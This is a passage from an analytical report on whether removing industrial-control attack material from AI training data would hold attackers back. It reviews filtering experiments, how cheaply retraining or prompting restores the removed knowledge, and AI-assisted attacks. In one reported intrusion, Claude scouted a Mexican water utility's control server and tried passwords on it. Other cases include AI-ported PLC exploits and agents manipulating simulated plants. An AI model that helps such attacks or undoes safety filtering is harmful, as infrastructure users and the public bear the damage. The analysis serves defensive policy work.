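| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits | Authorised break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
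| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A small utility can qualify for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most infrastructure operators. The utility needs a paid account, proof of identity, a description of its security work and a few security measures, such as a second login step. From 15 December 2026, that login step must also resist phishing. These requirements aren't difficult for a company with an IT department, but they may be for an owner who never changed the default password on a controller.

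The tier covers three of the five defensive tasks directly or nearly so: writing detection rules, analysing malware, and preparing exercises. Testing is more restricted, because authorised tests of systems such as power grids fall under Specialized Access, and an organisation does not qualify for that just by running critical infrastructure. Anthropic reviews each of those applications in depth with the US government. A small utility would normally hire outside testers anyway, and under the guide, testing firms apply for themselves.

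OpenAI has put more money into reaching small organisations. In September 2026, it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support through its Daybreak programme, and aimed for defenders to use the access within six months. Its priorities include water systems and electric grid operators. The Daybreak Blue access level covers common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. The promise followed an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others called for giving infrastructure operators advanced AI. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) noted that the letter contained no financial commitments.

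The terms of trusted-access programmes may put some utilities off. OpenAI's conditions for trusted cyber access require most customers to cover third parties' losses if anyone uses the customer's login credentials to break the rules, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. A private water company with a handful of employees might reasonably decline to join.

### Reaching small utilities through other companies

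Small utilities don't have to use the model themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, names Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation among the founding partners. These companies are meant to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The rules of the Cyber Verification Program also allow a security company to use the model on a customer's behalf if it gives the customer only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

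This addresses much of the objection about missing expertise, because a specialist chooses the questions and judges the answers. But Sabin reported that Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get the models free or who would cover the computing costs, and that it was unclear how partners would install fixes without disrupting utilities. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic's view that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The programme starts with a small group of providers.

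CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that frontier models help when defenders combine trusted access with quick decisions about which flaws matter and an effective way to fix them. A utility that can shut down its pumps for only one night a year gains little from a list of 200 flaws. Access to an unfiltered model would therefore make up for the lost knowledge, but a small utility would still have too few staff and too little time to make full use of that knowledge.

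Vetted access also works best for models that run on a developer's servers, while a pretraining filter matters most for open-weight models. In many cases, a developer could therefore filter the open-weight model that anyone can download and let defenders who need attack knowledge apply to use a hosted one. Unvetted users of hosted models would often lose little from a filter, because the safeguards on Anthropic's general models already block most cybersecurity work, according to the company.

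The arrangement doesn't work for plant owners who can't send data to an outside company. Anthropic normally requires participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data, though it makes some exceptions. An owner who has to keep network plans and control programs on site may therefore prefer an open-weight model, but would then have only the filtered version and whatever documents the staff could find.

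The third premise is probably true for a narrow filter because most defensive work doesn't depend on a model having memorised attack code and the people who do need the code can usually get it, not because industrial specialists are few. A broad filter is harder to defend on this premise because it would remove explanations that general security providers and self-taught defenders use. Some of them would get alternatives late or not at all.

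## What filtering does to a model's knowledge

The fourth premise is that a model trained without attack material will not gain the knowledge in it some other way. This premise would fail if the model inferred the missing knowledge from the remaining text, or if someone restored it later by retraining the model or putting the missing documents in a prompt. The main experiments on this question covered biology, medicine and ordinary software. None removed industrial attack material, so their results apply here only by analogy.

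### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments on language models. Their two-step filter used keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers related to biological weapons, and a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as the training, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

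The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used the classifier less than the design suggests. During the first 500 billion tokens, both of the main filtered versions dropped every document that matched the keyword list. Only one version used the classifier at all, to put harmless documents back in the final phase. Both filters therefore removed a lot of harmless biology text along with their target.

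O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can easily beat chance on the original test without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

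The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject, lowered those scores slightly more. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

To test whether the gap in the models' knowledge would last, the researchers retrained them on the 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training program adjusts its weights. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the other methods in the study. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit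 breaking, but it made no difference to the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 steps of retraining a large obstacle, since they took only about 17 hours on two processors. They thought an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to retrain on. Making the WMDP questions and document collections had cost more than $200,000.

Filtering gave little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complemented each other. But no combination of methods worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Teaching the models false biology showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

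### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they described this as a loss of one-third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The other two-thirds survived the filter. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

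The results probably differ from those in Deep Ignorance partly because the filters removed different amounts. O'Brien and colleagues accepted heavy losses of harmless biology, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which none of their tests of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop. The unfiltered Anthropic model also scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. If a model of that size learns almost nothing from a few thousand documents about attacks on controllers, filtering them out will barely change what it knows.

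The Anthropic project also showed that a classifier that does well in tests can still filter badly in use. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on sample documents. A large language model with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried using it as a second check after the small one. A model trained on the text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text.

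The researchers suspected that the sample documents, which language models had written, were unlike real web pages. Developers of a filter for industrial control system attacks could easily run into the same problem because they have so few real examples to work from.

### Filtering passages instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole research paper, even if only its appendix explains an attack. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. One reason was that GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Models can evidently learn from short passages in otherwise irrelevant documents.

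Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A small classifier identified the medical tokens. For some models, the researchers left those tokens in the text but stopped the model from learning to predict them, and for others they replaced the tokens with a blank marker. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

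Replacing the tokens had the largest effect. With this method, the biggest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

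Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. A larger model learns more from the same text, so removing that text reduces its knowledge more. This is encouraging, because the models that worry safety researchers are far larger than the ones in these experiments.

In a separate test, Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical papers to see how hard it is to restore the knowledge. The factor of 7,000 doesn't measure this. For comparison, they also retrained a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training, a procedure called unlearning. The largest model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to match an unfiltered one, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

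When some of the classifier's labels were deliberately corrupted, even small increases in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, but the filter will then remove more harmless text.

Rathi and Radford also warned that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. In the earlier invented example about rare targets, a filter that caught 93% of 20,000 documents would still leave about 1,400 in the training data. Those might be enough for a much larger model to learn the ability, even if a small model learned little from them.

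### Confining or suppressing the knowledge

Two newer methods change the training process as well as the text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model that the developer can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, cancels some of the gradients, which are the adjustments that training calculates for a model's parameters.

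The method reserves a few parameters for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled as unwanted adjusts only these parameters. During training on documents labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled documents can adjust all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

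This makes labelling errors less harmful. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unwanted documents that the classifier missed tend to adjust that part too. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all of them. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

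They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, or 92 million tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 350. The method was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering. It removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but training took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

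This approach could suit industrial attack material, which is hard to label. A developer could also keep the complete model for vetted defenders and release the reduced one, without training twice. But Shilov and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards, and biology made up 3.7% of their Wikipedia text. Nobody knows whether a reserved part of a model would specialise properly in a subject that makes up only a few documents in every hundred thousand or million.

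Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They first removed the most medical 20% of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They tested models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

Suppression made retraining much slower. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million it needed with filtering alone. In the smallest model, suppression multiplied the necessary text by about three. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as long as a few hundred research papers, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledged that such amounts are small in absolute terms.

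Suppression also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. When a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model doesn't learn from it, but if that document is also used for suppression, the model learns to predict it badly. An industrial filter would wrongly flag mainly security and engineering texts, so suppression could make a model worse at the subjects defenders ask about.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

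The clearest estimate of what a model loses through filtering comes from a study of protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as chatbots learn to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the data and then trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

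Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. As in the medical experiments, the gap grew with model size. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models' results on viral proteins only about a third as much as the unfiltered models'. On other proteins, the gains were nearly identical.

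Retraining on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single processor and cost $47 to $79. The price rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100. Neither figure includes finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

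| Study | Largest model | Content removed | Retraining needed to restore performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents with two or more listed biology terms | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, confined to deletable parameters | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | The most medical 20% of the text | 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with suppression |
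| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion protein tokens |

These figures aren't a basis for ranking the methods, because the researchers measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the wording of medical papers. A model can probably improve quickly at the second task just by picking up the vocabulary and style. But a person with modest funds, some technical skill and the right text could have done any of this retraining.

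The text needed to restore filtered knowledge may be easier to get for industrial attacks than for biological weapons. A filter only removes documents that the developer collected, and most of those would still be online. An attacker could gather several hundred public exploits and the best-known malware analyses without paying experts $200,000. Training on such a small collection might not teach a model much general competence, but it could restore the specific details the filter removed.

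### Moonshot's test on exploit writing

The test closest to industrial attacks involves exploits for ordinary software. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do.

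Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up this later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data, the text used between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It did not filter the original pretraining data.

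It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each task, the model received the program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the data removal.

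Removing the security data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. By Moonshot's count, the filtered model also scored lower than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% before further training, which raised that score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points without it. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore did not depend on that data.

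The most natural explanation is that practice at general programming also makes a model better at writing exploits. The comparison can't prove this, because the model may still have used what it learned about attacks in pretraining, and programming practice could have made that knowledge more useful. Moonshot may also have missed some security material. Filtering the pretraining data might therefore have lowered the score further, but the test doesn't show by how much. The published comparison also didn't measure how much retraining would close the gap.

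Some evidence points the other way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits despite strong general scores. One possible reason is that Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would contain little about them. If so, a lack of attack material did hold the model back for a while. But K3.1 Pro's later improvement suggests that a developer can make up much of the difference without adding such material on purpose.

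### Facts and skills

These results make more sense if filtering removes facts better than it removes skills. A fact here is something specific that a model could hardly know without reading it, such as the message layout of an unpublished protocol. A skill is a method that a model can assemble from many sources, such as finding bugs in a program. Thousands of ordinary documents contribute to a skill, so removing the few that apply it to attacks leaves most of it intact.

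The tests with abstracts in Deep Ignorance separate knowledge from skill. The filtered models often lacked the fact they needed, but they could usually find and use it when given the abstract. Moonshot's test is similar to giving the model the abstract, because it provides the source code and a hint. The flaws were also recent, so the model had little opportunity to memorise exploits for them. The test therefore mostly measures skill, and filtering should cause a modest drop in performance.

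O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why filtering has worked poorly against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. A model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific or engineering fact may appear in only a few documents. Rathi and Radford noted a related weakness in their own method. Their classifier looked for text about medicine, but the text that makes a model good at a subject may not seem to be about it. For exploit writing, that could include ordinary programming lessons, which no developer would remove from a coding model.

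Many subjects combine facts and skills, and how much of the filtered material a model can rebuild varies by subject. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some families of biological viruses out of the training data, the damage stayed mostly within those families, and the models did not simply fill the gap from what they knew about other viruses. Computer programs have more in common with one another than virus families do. A model that can write a program to read a temperature sensor already knows most of what it needs to write one that changes a setting.

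### Where industrial attack knowledge falls

A filter would keep the Modbus specification, which was enough to write the commands in the Lviv heating attack, and the many ordinary programs that use the protocol. Writing another such program is routine, so a filtered model would probably know almost as much about this kind of attack as an unfiltered one.

Triton is close to the opposite case, because a model that had read neither the leaked code nor the analyses of the malware could not deduce the safety controller's unpublished protocol from general engineering. The filter would have to remove both. Even then, a skilled model might help someone work out the protocol again from the legitimate software file that Triton's makers reverse-engineered.

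A known flaw in a controller lies somewhere between these cases. An advisory, which the filter would keep, may name the affected product and roughly describe the flaw, while the exploit supplies the remaining details. Moonshot's result suggests that a capable model can often turn a hint into a working exploit when it also has the source code. Manufacturers rarely publish their controllers' source code, so this would be harder for industrial equipment, but the Moonshot test does not show how much harder.

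Filtering mostly can't limit what a model knows about industrial plants. A model should know textbook engineering, such as how water behaves when a pump stops suddenly. The layout of a particular town's pumping station is probably not in any training set.

The experiments also removed far more text than a narrow industrial filter would. Deep Ignorance removed more than 8% of its documents and DETER removed 20% of its text, while a filter that took 20,000 attack documents out of a billion would remove 0.002%. The protein study gives some reason to think that a narrow filter can still work. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing 4.8%. But the protein models had few other sources for what they lost, while a model trained on engineering documentation would have many.

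Anyone who has the missing documents can also put them in the prompt. A hundred-page malware analysis is very roughly 60,000 tokens, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can read a million at once. For a subject with so few important documents, this is much less work than retraining.

The fourth premise therefore holds only for details that appear only in attack material, and only until someone supplies them again. These details are a small part of what an attacker needs, but they may include the protocols of some safety controllers, where an attack could do the most harm. Most of the recorded blackouts and heating failures involved openly documented protocols or the victim's own control software, and a filter would leave a model's knowledge of those largely intact.

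## Whether attackers would be held back

The fifth premise is that a model's lack of knowledge about attack material would hold attackers back, even though they have other sources of help. A direct test would give some people a filtered model and others an unfiltered one, and compare how well each group attacked industrial equipment in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have run one. The available evidence comes from attacks and experiments in 2026, which show what AI models contributed and, less clearly, which knowledge the models relied on.

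### The campaign against Siemens controllers

In their August 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The agencies described no outage, but they thought the attackers were refining these tools on particular controller models and studying the plants those controllers run, so that they could cause disruption later.

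The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to build working tools for such attacks, and that it helped attackers try more ways in and adapt to defences. But the advisory doesn't name the AI model, explain how the agencies recognised AI-written scripts, or estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. This is an expert judgement, presumably based on unpublished evidence, rather than a measurement of how much AI helped.

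Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, came to a similar view. He told Greig that AI had made it easier to get from a published flaw to a working script for people who could not have written the script themselves. Proctor also called the reported activity the first half of an attack and said that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That seems right if the aim is to stop a controller, but it is more doubtful if the aim is to cause planned damage, because an attacker who can read every value in a controller may still not know which valve each value belongs to.

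According to the advisory, the attackers combined public information about flaws with an open-source library that engineers use for ordinary automation work. This weakens the case for a narrow filter, which would keep both the library and the advisories that describe the flaws, so a model trained on the filtered text could have learned from them.

The model may also have learned from exploits in its training data how to turn a description of a flaw into a script, which would be a reason to filter them. The evidence in the advisory isn't enough to rule this out, but Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that general programming skill matters more. Removing descriptions of flaws as well would take away information that owners need for repairs, and attackers would still find them in public databases.

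### The attacks on American water utilities

Some attackers needed even less help. According to Greig, the intrusions at US water utilities in the summer of 2026 allegedly involved Iranian attackers targeting PLCs. Federal agencies had already warned in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers. The security company Forescout wrote that the water attacks disrupted operations and showed that attackers don't need sophisticated exploits when controllers are open to the internet.

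Many of the devices had default passwords or none, so an attacker could log in and misuse the controller's normal functions. Even if a filter removed every industrial exploit from a training set, a model trained on it could still help with each part of such an attack, because the relevant knowledge is in the manuals.

Easy targets of this kind will probably remain available for some time. Proctor said that most owners of exposed controllers don't know they are exposed, because an outside supplier set them up that way. The supply of easy targets limits what any filter can achieve, since an attacker who gets stuck on one controller can look for another with no password. But the water attacks are weaker evidence about the most severe harm. Interrupting a small utility's work through an open login is much easier than wrecking its pumps, and a filter might still matter for the harder task.

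### An AI model that pointed an attacker to a control system

In an intrusion in Mexico, an attacker got the idea of going after industrial equipment from a commercial AI model. The unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes this part of the campaign, based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

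The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the utility's industrial systems to the office network. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it, but Claude recognised what the server was for and rated it as an important target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in an automated login attempt. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems in any other way.

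Claude identified the server within hours, considerably faster than a person would have. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for the wider intrusion, with 49 modules based on publicly known techniques, and kept improving it as parts failed. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems but make those systems more visible to attackers already inside an office network.

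A filter for industrial attack material would probably have changed very little here, because a model that had never read about Stuxnet or Triton could have done what Claude did. To recognise the server, Claude needed to know what such products do, which their makers explain to customers. It needed only general knowledge to see that a water utility's controls are important, and the attempt to log in used a standard method from ordinary hacking.

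The case does suggest one way attack material might matter, since a model can bring up a subject that a person would not have thought to look up. A model trained on many detailed accounts of attacks on controllers may be more likely to propose an attack. Removing those accounts might make such suggestions rarer or vaguer, but the model would still learn from news stories that attackers target water utilities.

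### Moving an exploit between two controllers

In September 2026, Forescout reported an experiment on a more demanding task. Its researchers had a working exploit for one model of PLC and wanted to know whether AI could adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the exploit, a copy of the second controller's built-in software and a physical controller to test on. They had no source code for the second controller and no special equipment for observing what happened inside it.

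The attempt let the researchers run code of their choosing on the second controller without a password, but it took a great deal of human help. A researcher steered Claude away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied technical context, and the team had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6. The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage charges. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researcher's pay.

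Claude and the researcher spent most of that time on one obstacle specific to the second controller. Once they had overcome it, Claude produced two working versions of the exploit in 12 minutes. Both only made the controller send a network message. The researchers then asked Claude to build a program that would let them control the device remotely, and one of its attempts destroyed the controller.

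Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. It expected attackers to prefer easier methods for now because of the difficulty, cost and expertise involved, but it also expected all three to fall. It did not use the strongest models available, which its report identifies as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Forescout sells security products, but its account of what AI could do was fairly unflattering.

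This experiment is the best evidence that attack material helps a model, because it began with a working exploit. But the researchers supplied that exploit themselves, and it would have been just as useful to a model trained on filtered data, as long as that model could read code well. The experiment would have tested the premise better if the researchers had also run it without the exploit, or with a second model trained without attack code.

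Adapting the exploit to 20 controllers at the same price per controller would come to about $10,700 for the final stages, which many criminals could afford. They would have more trouble finding someone able to correct the model's mistakes and buying 20 controllers, plus replacements for the ones they broke, and a filter affects neither of these difficulties.

### Agents that attack a simulated plant

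Forescout's researcher worked closely with the model, whereas Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, tested whether AI agents could attack a process without human help. Agents are models that use software tools and decide their own next steps. They connected real PLCs from four manufacturers to simulations of four industrial processes, ranging from a single tank to four linked tanks whose levels affect one another.

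Each agent started with network access to a controller, so it did not have to break in. It received the controller's address, a description of the process, readings from the process, and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds. It also had general programming tools and public software for communicating with controllers. It had to work out which protocol the controller used, where it stored each value, and which values to change. Each run ended after 100 actions or one hour.

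The researchers tried five models three times on each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, for 240 runs in total. The agent reached its goal in 75 of them, or 31.3%. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, of 16 | Pairings with three successes, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
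| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Most failures happened at one of two points. In 98 runs, the agent never managed to read any data from the controller. Of these failures, 96 were on two of the four controllers, where only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever got a reading. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that mattered to the process but could not keep the process in the harmful state, often because the control program counteracted the change.

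Zhou and colleagues then tested which changes in conditions would help the agents. When they ran all four processes on software controllers that shared one common protocol, the agent got as far as changing a relevant value in all 60 runs. In a separate comparison, giving agents more detailed readings from the process raised the number of successful runs from 38 to 57 out of 90. The agents gained most from an easier protocol and better information about the plant, but the researchers did not test whether accounts of past attacks would also have helped.

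The test network had no internet connection, so the agents presumably had to rely on their training, the tools they received and the controllers' responses. PLCBench therefore imitates an attacker who works offline reasonably well, and that is when a filter should matter most. But the agents needed to know how to communicate with a controller and how a tank or heater behaves, and engineering documentation covers both. Differences in general ability could also explain why GPT 5.5 did so much better than the others.

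Zhou and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar protocols and missing plant knowledge slow agents down but are not lasting protection. A capable agent can recover much of the missing knowledge during the attack by trying something and watching what happens, whereas Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz before they could begin. However, the study's simulated plants were much simpler than Natanz and had no operators to step in, and nobody measured damage to equipment. The protective functions were also part of the control program the agent was manipulating, while a real plant may have separate safety controllers or mechanical valves.

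### Knowledge of a protocol and the ability to use it

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) separated knowledge from practical skill more clearly. It tested five models on 81 tasks about digital electricity substations. In 30 tasks, the models had to interpret files that describe a substation's equipment, and in another 30 they had to analyse recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, they had to interact with live software that imitated substation devices, for example by operating a circuit breaker.

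GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 86.4%, followed by the open-weight Qwen3.5 with 76.6%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, scored 43.3%. The models did well on the vocabulary of the main substation standard and on reading the files. They were less reliable on the live tasks, where they lost track of earlier steps or tried to change read-only values.

The researchers also wrote a set of tools that turned common protocol operations into ready-made functions. The next table compares the models' scores on the live tasks with and without the tools.

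| Model | Live tasks without the special tools | Live tasks with the special tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The models had the same knowledge in both columns, so the practical difficulty of using the protocols correctly held them back. Industroyer's makers had similar trouble in 2016. A competent programmer can write tools for handling the protocols from the standards, which a filter would leave in the training data, and any number of people can then use those tools.

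Keppler and colleagues tested emulated devices, which may be more forgiving than real protection relays, and the models they used are now old. Their tasks also tested single steps more than complete attacks. The results still suggest that good tools can improve a model's performance in an attack more than a filter is likely to reduce it.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on whole attacks against simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and ends at an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the IT part of the range. GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches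 Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The network was small and undefended, and the model started from inside it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could attack a well-protected plant.

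AISI has since reported a more impressive result on a network that is harder to attack but not industrial. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company's office network, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

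Many industrial attacks begin in an office network, so skill at attacking ordinary IT systems matters for them too. The IT steps stopped the earlier models on Cooling Tower, and the newest models are evidently much better at such steps. That progress depends on general hacking skill, which a filter for industrial attack material would not reduce. The filter could weaken a model only at the steps that come after the IT ones.

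### A novice, a criminal and a state team

How much a filter would hinder attackers also depends on what they already know and what else they can use. Suppose a novice, a competent criminal and a state team all have web search and ordinary hacking tools as well as a language model.

The novice can't program and has never worked in a plant. A model may help this person more than either of the others, since it can find an exposed controller's manual, explain it and write a script. Little of that help comes from attack material. If the novice asks a filtered model about known malware, the model can search for a report and explain it, much as the filtered models in Deep Ignorance could answer questions when given an abstract.

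A filter could still cause a novice some trouble. The search may not turn up the right report, or the model may fill a gap in its knowledge with an invented detail that an expert would spot. But a novice who can't correct a model's mistakes would struggle with advanced attacks anyway. Forescout's researcher had to intervene repeatedly, even when starting from a working exploit. A novice's realistic target is a controller with a default password, and a filter does nothing to protect such a controller.

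The competent criminal can break into company networks but knows little about industrial equipment. They could collect public exploits and malware analyses and give them to the model, as Forescout did. A filter would then delay them by the hours or days spent searching. The delay might matter to someone who has already broken in and could lose access at any moment, but an attacker can do most of this work beforehand.

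A delay could also make the criminal choose a different attack. Someone who wants a ransom can often stop production by encrypting the company's office computers, without attacking a controller. The filter might then have prevented damage to equipment, though not the crime itself. This is probably the most useful effect a filter could have on criminals. It depends on industrial attacks being only slightly more attractive than the alternatives, and nobody has good evidence about that.

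A filter would make almost no difference to a state team, which has programmers, engineers, money and perhaps spies. Such a team can buy the target's equipment, keep an archive of captured malware and retrain an open-weight model on that archive for less than an engineer's daily wage. Triton's makers worked out an unpublished protocol by themselves in 2017, before AI could help much. Sandworm's October 2022 attack relied on control software already running in the victim's network.

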